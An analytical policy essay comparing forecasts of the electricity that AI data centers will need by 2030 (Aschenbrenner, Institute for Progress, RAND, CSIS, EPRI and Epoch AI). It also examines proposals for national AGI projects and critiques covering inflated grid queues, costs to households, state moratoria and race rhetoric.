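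| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The 2030 cluster alone would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. He estimated that AI worldwide, including inference and competing developers, would need as much power by then as the United States produces today, although only some of the data centers would be American.

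His 100 gigawatts is 20 times the size that Fist and Datta expected for the same year. Much of the gap comes from his assumption that each H100-equivalent would need about 1 kilowatt in every year of the table. He expected only limited gains in energy efficiency. Larger gains would shrink the figure, and over six years the effect could be large.

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. He expected the trillion-dollar cluster to run superintelligence, or to produce AGI if that proved harder than he thought. On his schedule, the largest cluster of 2027 would draw around 3 gigawatts, somewhat less than the minimum the Institute for Progress wanted for a special compute zone.

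This complicates his appeal to urgency. He wrote that a company might wait a year for chips but much longer for power, land and permits. In mid-2024, a developer planning a 2027 cluster therefore had to find power under the rules then in force. On his timeline, new federal rules would mostly help clusters built after AGI.

### Gas, permits and federal land

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to power the clusters with natural gas. A 10-gigawatt cluster would take only a few percent of American gas production. For the 100-gigawatt cluster, he proposed using gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania, which was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. That could generate just under 150 gigawatts with simple generators, or 250 with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He calculated that 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in less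 than a year.

The well count is too low on his own figures. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day each, 1,200 wells would fuel between 50 and 83 gigawatts, so the cluster would need 1,440 to 2,400. Forty rigs could drill those in 12 to 20 months, so his conclusion that fuel would not be the obstacle still holds.

The generating plants are the weaker part of his plan. He estimated that they would cost about $100 billion and that companies could build combined-cycle plants in two years. Fist and Datta allowed three years and reported that the largest turbine maker had no capacity left this decade.

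Aschenbrenner blamed the remaining delays on policy and called the barriers "entirely self-made". He wanted exemptions from NEPA, a federal fix for transmission permits, and changes at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states. He also wanted Washington to override utility regulation and use its powers to open land and rights of way. Technology companies, in his view, would have to relax their own climate commitments. If the country refused to rely on gas, he argued, it should at least deregulate enough to allow very large solar, battery, small-reactor and geothermal projects. He did not specify which laws or sites officials should use, but Fist and Datta later did so in their five proposed executive actions.

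### Why the clusters should be in America, and who would guard them

Developers short of power were considering building data centers in the Middle East, where governments offered plenty of it. Aschenbrenner objected that a host government could steal a trained model, which is easier with physical access to the machines. It could also seize the data center and run AGI itself, or threaten to do either. He thought the location of data centers mattered more than that of chip factories. He compared relying on foreign chips to relying on foreign uranium deposits, and building AGI data centers abroad to keeping nuclear weapons there. He would have accepted sites in close democratic allies, and he preferred to leave much chip manufacturing to Japan and South Korea.

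In the chapter on security, he went beyond the special compute zones and asked for data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. The National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the defenses. He doubted that companies could manage this alone and expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

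Inference clusters hold copies of the same model, so they would need the same protection. If Aschenbrenner was right about the threat, the government would have to guard many sites near cities as well as the few remote training sites that concerned the Institute for Progress.

Aschenbrenner's chapters on China complicate the premise that computing power decides the race. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, so he thought it might well outbuild America on the largest clusters. He expected American developers to stay ahead if they kept China from stealing their better algorithms, which would be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. On that account, keeping secrets does more for the American lead than building quickly, though he wrote that after AGI "having the most compute will probably still really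 matter".

### What the Commission and SCSP asked for

The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first of the ten it considered most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." Aschenbrenner would have called much of what this definition covers superintelligence.

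The recommendation gave no date for AGI. It proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the defense secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

Neither action mentions power plants, transmission lines or federal land. Officials could perhaps have counted gas turbines as part of the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" that the rating covers, but the recommendation doesn't specify this. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, since the Army ran that project and the Commission mainly proposed paying private companies. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the Commission gave no specific funding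 plan.

SCSP came closer to an infrastructure plan. Its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), forecast that "the next level of AGI is expected to be here this year". This was a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, because SCSP was forecasting the next step on a published scale that divides AGI into levels. The memo also said that "virtuoso" levels had not arrived.

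The memo proposed several government "moonshots" at once, beginning with an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead the project, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop Covid-19 vaccines. SCSP expected a base to offer "rapid permitting" and help from military engineers. That is optimistic, because NEPA would apply there too, and the memo didn't request an exemption. It also didn't specify the cluster's size or power source.

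SCSP also wanted a national infrastructure bank to offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity for AGI projects. As evidence of China's advantage, it cited the country's 2022 electricity generation of about 8,950 terawatt-hours, compared with 4,439 in the United States. Total output is weak evidence of how much power a country can spare for a new cluster, and Aschenbrenner's comparison of new capacity is better.

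The race argument has continued without its early dates for AGI. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal from after November 2025, Benson Pham called for a National AGI Consortium to coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared computing. Industry would hold a majority on its board, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. Pham described a "rapidly closing window" but didn't say when AGI would come, so his case can depend only on competition with China.

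### How much a national project could speed things up

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what such a project would achieve, which neither the Commission nor SCSP did. It assumes that the government would start the project, pool private companies' AI computing, and raise spending to the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. Apollo's peak share of 0.8 percent would be about $244 billion a year today.

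They concluded that such a project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run at the time. On existing trends, developers would reach that scale about two years later.

Berg and Ho made the estimate in two ways:

1. They spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware and chips improving by 30 percent a year per dollar. A 100-day run at 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed gave 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
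2. They projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave a national stock equal to 27 million H100s. Using most of it for 100 days gave about 3 × 10^29.

Going by Nvidia's projected sales, American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, so the project would need little extra money. The speed-up would come from using everyone's chips to train one model. Berg and Ho estimated that this pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year, but they didn't count the cost of taking most of the country's AI chips away from paying users for more than three months.

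They also concluded that power would not hold the project back. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants due in 2027, and expected the government to use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. Their estimate makes the doubtful assumption that chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed also draw 40 percent of their maximum power. Such chips can still draw most of their maximum power. At the 80 percent load that Fist and Datta assumed, the cluster would need nearly 15 gigawatts, well over the planned gas capacity.

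They also assume that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If that rate had held from 2024, the 100 million H100-equivalents in Aschenbrenner's table would need about 13 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 100.

Berg and Ho stressed that they were neither recommending nor predicting a national project. They assumed ample money and political support. They warned that the conditions for such a project might include a war, for example over Taiwan, which could disrupt the chip supply. They also warned that developers need time for test runs before a jump of this size.

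### Would a declared race provoke rivals?

A foreign government that accepted Aschenbrenner's premises would have strong reasons to resist an American project, because it would expect permanent subordination if the United States reached AGI first. A giant cluster at a known site would be an obvious target for sabotage. Critics add that announcing a race can help to start one, because governments react to one another's declarations. SCSP gave these critics an example when it asked the National Security Council, in its memo, for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" rival AGI systems that others turned into weapons against the United States, alongside cooperation on AGI security.

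The early evidence that China was racing toward AGI was thin. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders probably had not yet grasped AGI's importance. SCSP pointed to two Beijing research institutes whose goal is AGI, and to Xi Jinping's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is about AI in general. Pham, writing later, could cite more evidence, including a trillion-yuan (about $138 billion) state investment fund for frontier technologies such as AI.

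Aschenbrenner replied that China would recognize the importance of AGI whatever Washington announced, once AI began automating software engineering and companies were building trillion-dollar clusters. He dismissed a treaty as unrealistic because either side could break it and gain a decisive lead within months. He thought a large American lead was safer than a close race, because the United States could stop for six months to make its systems safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

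This is a serious argument for wanting a lead, but it doesn't show that a government would use that lead to work on safety. The fear that makes a treaty unstable would also discourage a pause, especially if officials couldn't tell how far behind China was. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be the most dangerous.

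The belief that AGI will give a decisive lead seems to drive the policy at least as much as AGI's expected date does. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the government after a hypothetical AGI breakthrough. Those who thought AGI would favor whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Others' advice depended on how much time they thought remained and how they defined AGI. Role-playing exercises can't settle who was right, but these suggest that people who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about what to do.

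### What if AGI takes longer?

The other direct objection is that the 2027 forecast may be wrong. If the emergency didn't come, the country would still have to live with the results of weakening environmental review and state regulation to prepare for it. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in being believed. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. That is a reason to check the figures independently, though it doesn't make the forecast false.

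Part of Aschenbrenner's answer was that AI revenue could pay for the clusters before AGI arrived. He thought one large technology company could be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would be more than enough. He also argued that security takes years to develop, so waiting until AGI is certain would mean starting too late.

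The point about security is stronger, because unneeded precautions would do less harm than the theft of an AGI. The commercial reply can justify private investment in data centers, but it does little to support NEPA exemptions or federal control of utility rules. If ordinary profits are reason enough to build, companies can build under the usual rules. Emergency powers are justified only if AGI is likely to arrive soon, or at least has a substantial chance of doing so.

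## The case from electricity demand: RAND and CSIS

Researchers at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also urged the government to hurry, but they based their argument on electricity demand. They forecast how much power AI data centers would need by 2030 and pointed out that power plants and transmission lines take years to build. In a February 2025 newsletter, RAND attributed the coming demand to larger training runs and widespread use of AI, without mentioning AGI. The term doesn't appear in CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* or its companion paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, although CSIS did write about winning a global race for AI.

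### RAND's forecast

Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim published RAND's forecast, *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, in January 2025. They projected total demand from the supply of AI chips, much as Fist and Datta had, and demand at the largest single site by extrapolating the growth in training computation.

They estimated that AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of 10.7 gigawatts at the start of 2025. From there, RAND's figures run as follows:

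- In 2025, data centers would add 10 gigawatts, more than the whole generating capacity of Utah, for a total of about 21.
- By 2027, they could need 68 gigawatts, nearly twice what all the world's data centers needed in 2022.
- By 2030, they could need 327 gigawatts.
- One training run could need 1 gigawatt at a single location by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030.

The totals are for the whole world. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, likened 327 gigawatts to the capacity of a state such as California, but demand on California's main grid has never passed 52 gigawatts. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* compared California with the 68-gigawatt figure instead, which fits, and kept RAND's condition that chip supply keeps growing exponentially.

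Going from 68 to 327 gigawatts in three years means multiplying capacity by about 1.7 each year, or doubling it every 16 months. At that rate, data centers would add about 133 gigawatts in 2030 alone, 13 times as much as in 2025. Chip factories would have to expand just as quickly, and companies would have to pay for the chips. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, puts the big cloud companies' AI spending in 2025 at $371 billion. It calculates that this buys about 10 gigawatts of capacity, and that the power bought per dollar should stay roughly constant. On those assumptions, 133 gigawatts would cost nearly $5 trillion in one year, about a sixth of American GDP.

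According to EPRI, RAND took its growth rate of 70 percent a year from Epoch AI's 2024 study of how fast factories could increase production of AI chips. That study gave a range of 30 to 100 percent, with 70 as the middle case. Over five years, 10 gigawatts would grow to 37 gigawatts at 30 percent a year, about 140 at 70 percent, and 320 at 100 percent. The study covered only what factories could make, not whether customers would want all of it or could find power for it.

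EPRI also assumed 70 percent annual growth but got 140 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, less than half of RAND's figure. Most of the gap comes from an extra year of growth in RAND's forecast. RAND's numbers make sense only as year-end totals, while EPRI counted five years of growth from 2025. The extra year alone would raise EPRI's figure to about 240 gigawatts. The rest of the gap comes from RAND's slightly higher starting point and faster growth before 2027. At this growth rate, forecasts "by 2030" can't be compared without a more precise date.

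### CSIS's scenarios

Karl Smith, an economic consultant, and three CSIS researchers started from investment and covered only the United States. They considered three scenarios for how long the boom that followed ChatGPT would last. If AI changed the economy as much as electricity and cheap steel did between 1870 and 1914, the boom would continue for eight years or more. If AI resembled the personal computer, which transformed office work but not the wider economy, the boom would fade after 2028. In the third scenario, modeled on the dot-com boom, it would last only two years, which meant it was already ending when they wrote. They included the shorter scenarios because markets have been wrong before.

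The calculation had four steps:

1. Project American investment in AI from Census Bureau data for 2014 to 2024.
2. Convert the spending into H100-equivalents, assuming that the cost of each falls by 48 percent a year.
3. Convert the chips into power, assuming that an H100-equivalent needs 1,400 watts in 2024 and 249 watts in 2030.
4. Subtract older chips, written off over five years.

In the longest scenario, companies would add 39 gigawatts in 2030, up from 3 in 2024. AI's total demand would rise from 4 gigawatts to 84 over the same period, close to the main Texas grid's peak output of about 85. That means demand would multiply by 1.66 each year, almost the same rate as RAND's.

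Step 2 is the weakest. CSIS took its rate from Fist and Datta's estimate that performance per dollar triples about every two years once better algorithms are included. Tripling in two years lowers the cost of computation by 42 percent a year, not the 48 percent CSIS used. More seriously, better algorithms don't make chips cheaper or reduce the power they use. Because CSIS let the price of computation fall much faster than its power use, each dollar in the model buys more gigawatts every year. EPRI expected price and efficiency to improve at similar rates and cancel out. At EPRI's price of about $37 billion a gigawatt, the $2.35 trillion that CSIS expected companies to spend would buy about 63 gigawatts, before subtracting any worn-out chips.

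CSIS also considered whether the data centers were affordable. Interest and depreciation on them would rise from about $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. American businesses already spent $5.2 trillion on interest and depreciation in 2023, so CSIS judged the increase large but bearable. To test whether AI could earn the money back, it calculated that a 42 percent rise in software engineers' productivity would cover the cost, and described this as companies doing the same work with 40 percent fewer engineers. But a 42 percent rise would let a company cut only about 30 percent of its engineers, and cutting 40 percent would take a rise of about 67 percent.

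Chip supply also looked manageable, which left electricity as the main obstacle. In 2030, the industry would need 159 million H100-equivalents, between 15 and 50 percent of what TSMC could produce, although some of TSMC's other customers might have to go elsewhere. The authors acknowledged that a war over Taiwan would invalidate the estimate.

The 84-gigawatt figure applies only to the longest scenario. CSIS made that clear in the abstract but omitted the condition in the conclusion, where it wrote that AI "will require" 84 gigawatts. OpenAI, which had just announced its $500 billion plan with SoftBank, helped pay for both CSIS papers and stood to gain from most of the policies in them. CSIS disclosed the funding, and its forecast isn't far from others, but using the longest scenario in the conclusion favored OpenAI.

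### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast for 2030 | All AI, worldwide | All AI, United States | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 327 GW | — | Up to 8 GW, at one site |
| CSIS, longest scenario | — | 84 GW | — |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Over 100 GW | Over 50 GW | 4 to 16 GW |

EPRI and Epoch AI got their totals in four ways. Extending the recent growth in installed Nvidia chips gave 120 gigawatts worldwide, and using RAND's growth rate gave 140. Assuming that the big cloud companies keep raising spending 40 percent a year gave 100, although the method described in EPRI's footnote comes to about 160. Bloomberg Intelligence's much more cautious forecast of 5 percent annual spending growth still gave 60. The Institute for Progress forecast of 130 more gigawatts falls near the top of this range.

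They then judged the American share to be half of each total. The International Energy Agency put the American share of electricity use by all data centers at 45 percent, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study that Pilz led, found 75 percent of the AI computing power in its dataset in the United States. Half of RAND's 327 gigawatts would be about 164, twice the CSIS figure. RAND, however, argued that the American share could shrink. It warned that companies short of power might build abroad, which would weaken American competitiveness and increase the risk of theft.

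EPRI and Epoch AI estimated how fast the power needed for a single training run would grow by dividing the growth in training computation by the growth in run length and chip efficiency. Historically, that gave 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year. They expected run lengths to grow more slowly because many runs already last more than 100 days, so they raised their central estimate to 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from around 100 megawatts in early 2025, they projected that a single run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

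The estimates for single runs agree better than the totals. RAND's 8 gigawatts is in the middle of EPRI's range, and the 5 gigawatts that Fist and Datta expected is near the bottom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the system with the highest power needs was Summit, a 13-megawatt government machine, in January 2019 and xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus in March 2025. The power needs of leading systems doubled every 13 months over that period. Another five years at that pace would produce a system of about 7 gigawatts, which is consistent with the estimates for single runs.

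EPRI's figure is for a training run, though, while RAND's is for a single site. A company that can train across several sites, as Google has, doesn't need 8 gigawatts from one grid connection. Epoch AI also cautioned that it hadn't modeled the limits on power supply in detail, so it couldn't be sure that even its own forecast was feasible. Its earlier paper, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated in 2024 that a network of American data centers could support a training run of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

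### What RAND and CSIS recommended

RAND's first recommendations were general. In the newsletter, it suggested simpler permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers, more efficient chips, and further research. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI action plan, Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues submitted *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (2025), which listed the steps they considered most urgent for expanding energy capacity. Two months later, RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) commented on the Energy Department's plan to host data centers, including how to power them with electricity generated on and off the site.

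By December, RAND researchers were advising the government to start with existing infrastructure. Responding to a request from the Energy Department, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) listed 66 barriers in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* and concluded that permits, regulation and supply chains would hold up most new grid construction until 2030. They judged the Rockport power plant in Indiana the most feasible single site and estimated that it could provide 4.2 gigawatts of firm capacity by 2030. Two others, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth in Ohio and the Wansley power plant in the Southeast, would need federal investment first.

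RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) rated 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants, and found moderate potential at most of them. The best site would fall short of the 5 gigawatts that Fist and Datta wanted as a minimum for one cluster, a discouraging result for special compute zones. One of the three highest-ranked sites was Stargate, a private project in Texas. The four priorities in RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* were better federal planning and permitting, faster grid connections, technology that gets more out of existing lines, and extra generation and reduced demand during emergencies.

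CSIS began its recommendations by explaining why the grid had no power to spare. American generating capacity had grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts, but much of the growth was in wind and solar, not firm power. Grid operators count only the capacity they can expect from each plant at peak demand. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95 percent of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. At those rates, replacing a gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. CSIS estimated that total US capacity, counted this way, had stagnated or even fallen.

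Companies planned between 30 and 70 gigawatts of new gas plants by 2030. By a rough estimate using PJM's percentages, those plants plus five years of solar at 2024's record pace would add about 43 to 74 gigawatts of effective capacity, not counting batteries. SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 80 gigawatts of American data centers that could open by 2030. If all of them open, the shortage looks real. New supply could roughly match EPRI's 50 gigawatts of AI demand if other users took little of it, but CSIS didn't expect other users to take so little.

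CSIS thought Washington could do little before 2030 except clear obstacles, because projects already under way would supply nearly all the new power. It wanted the government to use emergency powers for permits and late-stage transmission lines, especially around Northern Virginia, where new data centers faced waits of up to seven years. It also proposed letting companies run data centers on private grids without federal oversight. Under its plan, data centers would need the Energy Department's approval to buy power directly from existing nuclear plants, perhaps on condition that they financed an equal amount of new generation.

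CSIS's plan relied on nuclear power after 2030. States, data center companies and power developers would apply together to become "nuclear computation hubs", with at least 2 gigawatts each of data centers and nuclear capacity per hub. The Energy Department would contract to buy the output of new reactors and later resell it, with a target of 10 gigawatts under construction by 2030. Congress would add money to a federal grid fund and expand the Energy Department's authority to approve transmission routes to include gas pipeline routes.

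Some of this matches Fist and Datta's plan, including federal loans, faster permits, support for geothermal energy and an end to the clean-power requirement in Biden's order, but the differences are larger. Fist and Datta wanted Washington to create new sites for training, on federal land where possible, and looked for ways around state law. CSIS put the country's largest existing cluster first and accepted that states control most decisions about electricity. It considered federal land useful only where a site could get power quickly, and preferred to use that land for power plants. Fist and Datta made federal help in their zones conditional on protecting AI models. CSIS set no security conditions and instead asked for things such as new generation or easier state permits. It also worried more about household electricity bills and wanted federal money to cover grid costs that customers would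 otherwise pay.

### Urgency without AGI, and its limits

Exponential growth in electricity demand can justify starting power projects early without any view about AGI, because the projects take longer than demand takes to multiply. At RAND's rate, demand grows about 14-fold in five years, roughly the time a new gas plant or grid connection needed in 2025. A utility would have to commit to the plants when demand was only 7 percent of what they were meant to serve. If it started a year late, it would be 40 percent short when the time came.

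The same arithmetic limits the harm from overbuilding only while growth continues. If demand arrives a year later than forecast, the surplus disappears within a year. If growth stops, the surplus lasts for decades because the plants and lines do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) warned that customers then pay for the surplus, but also noted that forecasting too little demand raises the risk of blackouts. The important question is therefore when growth will end, and the forecasts are least useful for predicting that. EPRI was confident that fourfold annual growth in training computation would slow by the 2030s but couldn't predict when. Many of the assets that RAND and CSIS wanted would open at about that time.

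Forecasts of American demand may also count the same planned data center more than once, because developers often ask several utilities to connect it. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, found that American projections of data center demand exceeded what chip makers could supply, given demand elsewhere. CIO Dive reported that meeting the projections would take 90 percent of the world's chips through 2030, and that the consultancy did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The finding concerns projections that utilities and grid operators use, so it doesn't refute CSIS, which built its own model, but it casts doubt on any estimate drawn from lists of planned projects.

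The similarity between the forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. RAND took its growth rate from Epoch AI, which helped write the EPRI paper. CSIS used Fist and Datta's figure for chip prices and adjusted its model to fit SemiAnalysis's data, so the 80 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's tracking isn't independent support for CSIS's 84.

Belief in AGI can also enter these forecasts through investment. CSIS noted that leading AI companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation of an economic transformation as large as the Second Industrial Revolution. Forecasts of electricity demand based on that spending, or on the chips it buys, therefore partly reflect investors' hopes. If investors stopped believing that something like AGI was coming, they could cut spending long before 2030, and demand for power would fall too.

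## The case against building this fast or on these terms

A utility that builds power plants to meet these forecasts is making the same bet as the investors, and so are its customers. Some critics doubt that the demand is real. Others object that households and neighbors bear the burden, or that companies use talk of a race to win subsidies and escape regulation. Still others want AI to advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The objections about demand and the burden on households hold whatever one believes about AGI. The objection to race talk rests partly on doubt that AGI is near, while the safety argument, in its 2026 form, assumes something close to the opposite.

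### Demand that may never arrive

In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that even top officials believed this and that companies built hundreds of power plants nobody needed. He feared that AI would lead to a repeat, with hundreds of billions of dollars of excess construction.

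Part of the problem is how utilities learn about future demand. When a developer asks for a grid connection, the utility adds the request to its queue, which planners use to forecast load. If a developer wants one 500-megawatt data center and asks four utilities for power to see which can deliver first, each utility lists 500 megawatts, and the lists add up to 2,000. Asking several utilities at once has become almost standard for data centers, according to Latitude Media. Speculators without customers or financing also join queues, hoping to profit from a place in line. In Texas, they only had to fill out an information form, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, though the grid operator has since made plans to review requests in groups and pick out the mature ones.

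Utilities have no standard way to screen these projects, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's official advocate for utility customers, complained that the load forecast for PJM relied on widely varying rules about which data centers to count, and that outsiders couldn't see the thresholds even the stricter utilities used.

By August 2026, developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts of power, about four-fifths of what all existing American power plants can generate. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected utilities to supply only 28 percent of the requested power, Techstrong.it reported. If duplicate requests accounted for the rest, each real project would be in three or four queues on average.

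But 28 percent of 1,066 gigawatts is still about 300 gigawatts, more than three times the AI demand in CSIS's longest scenario for 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wood Mackenzie counted every kind of data center and estimated what utilities would eventually supply. Still, the comparison supports the best reply to the critics, from Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley. He agreed that developers routinely file duplicate requests, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), he thinks the crunch will be smaller than the queues suggest but still more than the grid can handle. RAND and the Institute for Progress also based their forecasts on chip production, which duplicate requests don't affect. The critics have a stronger case against utilities' plans than against the blueprints.

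More efficient models could also undermine the chip-based forecasts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivaled OpenAI's on some measures but cost far less to train and used far less power. If other developers could match that efficiency, they might need fewer chips and less electricity than the blueprints projected.

The history of data centers gives this argument some support. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) noted that data centers' total energy use stayed fairly stable until 2017, because better technology offset most of the growth in their number. Around 2018, when dedicated AI servers arrived, growth began to exceed efficiency gains. Data centers' share of American electricity use more than doubled between 2018 and 2023.

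The alarm over DeepSeek faded within months. Latitude Media reported that utilities were asking for record rate increases, and EPRI and Epoch AI still found training power rising, as one would expect from Fist and Datta's argument about better algorithms. Efficiency has therefore not reduced total power use since AI servers arrived, though these figures can't show how much of the growth came from efficiency making AI cheaper. The pattern will last only as long as customers want better models, and Lovins considered that demand very uncertain.

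### Who pays for the power

A regulated utility recovers the cost of new plants and lines from its customers over decades. If a data center's rates don't cover the cost of what the utility built for it, other customers make up the difference. They pay even more if the data center closes early or never opens.

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the state legislature's research agency, found that household electricity bills there could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. Virginia is unusual, so this projection is a poor guide to bills elsewhere, but some of the causes also exist in other states. Lovins cited Harvard researchers who found that utilities often seemed to shift part of data centers' costs to existing customers, relying on data the utilities kept secret. Colorado's largest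 utility offers data centers a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and other customers make up the lost revenue.

Neighbors also complain about noise, water use, air pollution and secret deals with local officials. Some measures meant to protect households from higher electricity bills could make these problems worse. The GRID Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require data centers to have their own power source. Trump asked technology companies for a similar voluntary commitment in March. If that source is gas turbines, nearby households get the exhaust and noise. Building on federal land, as the blueprints prefer, would also give those households less influence, because local authorities have less say there.

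In 2026 state and local governments began to respond:

- **Maine:** The legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, on data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, which counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June.
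- **New York:** On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause in state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Her office described it as lasting up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's commentary, pointed out that the order sets no such limit.
- **Arizona:** The state stopped granting new sales-tax breaks to data centers for three years. The existing program costs it about $38 million a year, according to Tech Newsday's *Arizona freezes new data center tax breaks for three years*.
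- **Local governments:** More than 150 cities, towns and counties were considering restrictions in July, according to CoStar News' *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development* (2026).

New York's ban on data center construction gave up less than the headlines implied. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to ban their construction*, stressed how few the state already had. The law firm Linklaters counted nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in New York's queue, but that figure is open to the same doubts as other queues. Support for a moratorium is no longer confined to the left. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act on a national moratorium before they lost their majority.

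The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, figures quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. These are national totals for existing data centers, so they can't show whether a new one would benefit the people living near it.

A better reply is to concede the complaint about bills and change who pays. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress asked Congress to authorize a Grid Infrastructure Fund. Developers that joined would pay the full cost of serving their data centers and contribute to an insurance pool, which would protect other customers if a promised data center was never built. Lovins had proposed something similar a year earlier, with developers guaranteeing their payments through bonds or insurance. If regulators enforced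 such terms, they would resolve most of the argument about bills, but the noise, water use and exhaust would remain. People would also still disagree about priorities, since someone who expects AGI within a few years may consider $37 a month a small price.

### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has made the most developed case against framing AI as a race with China. Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026), a historian and the institute's two directors, put it most forcefully in *The Great AI Grift*. They argued that the AI industry needs more capital than evidence of demand can justify, so it needs the government to underwrite the risk, and that companies get this support by presenting AGI as something the United States must reach before China. Under this logic, they wrote, "any restraint on corporate power is recast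 as an impediment to national-security interests."

The AI Now Institute traced the use of China as an argument against regulation back to the mid-2010s. Industry had warned about China when it opposed a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In the institute's account, the same warning was later used to justify subsidies as well as lighter rules, starting under Biden, who attached a few conditions. OpenAI threatened to move its business abroad if it didn't get enough support. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) added that the largest companies gain from a data center boom even if AI disappoints. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) makes a similar argument. It attributes the buildout to subsidies, tax rates and deregulation, and suggests that a government able to do this much for AI could do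 as much for the public good.

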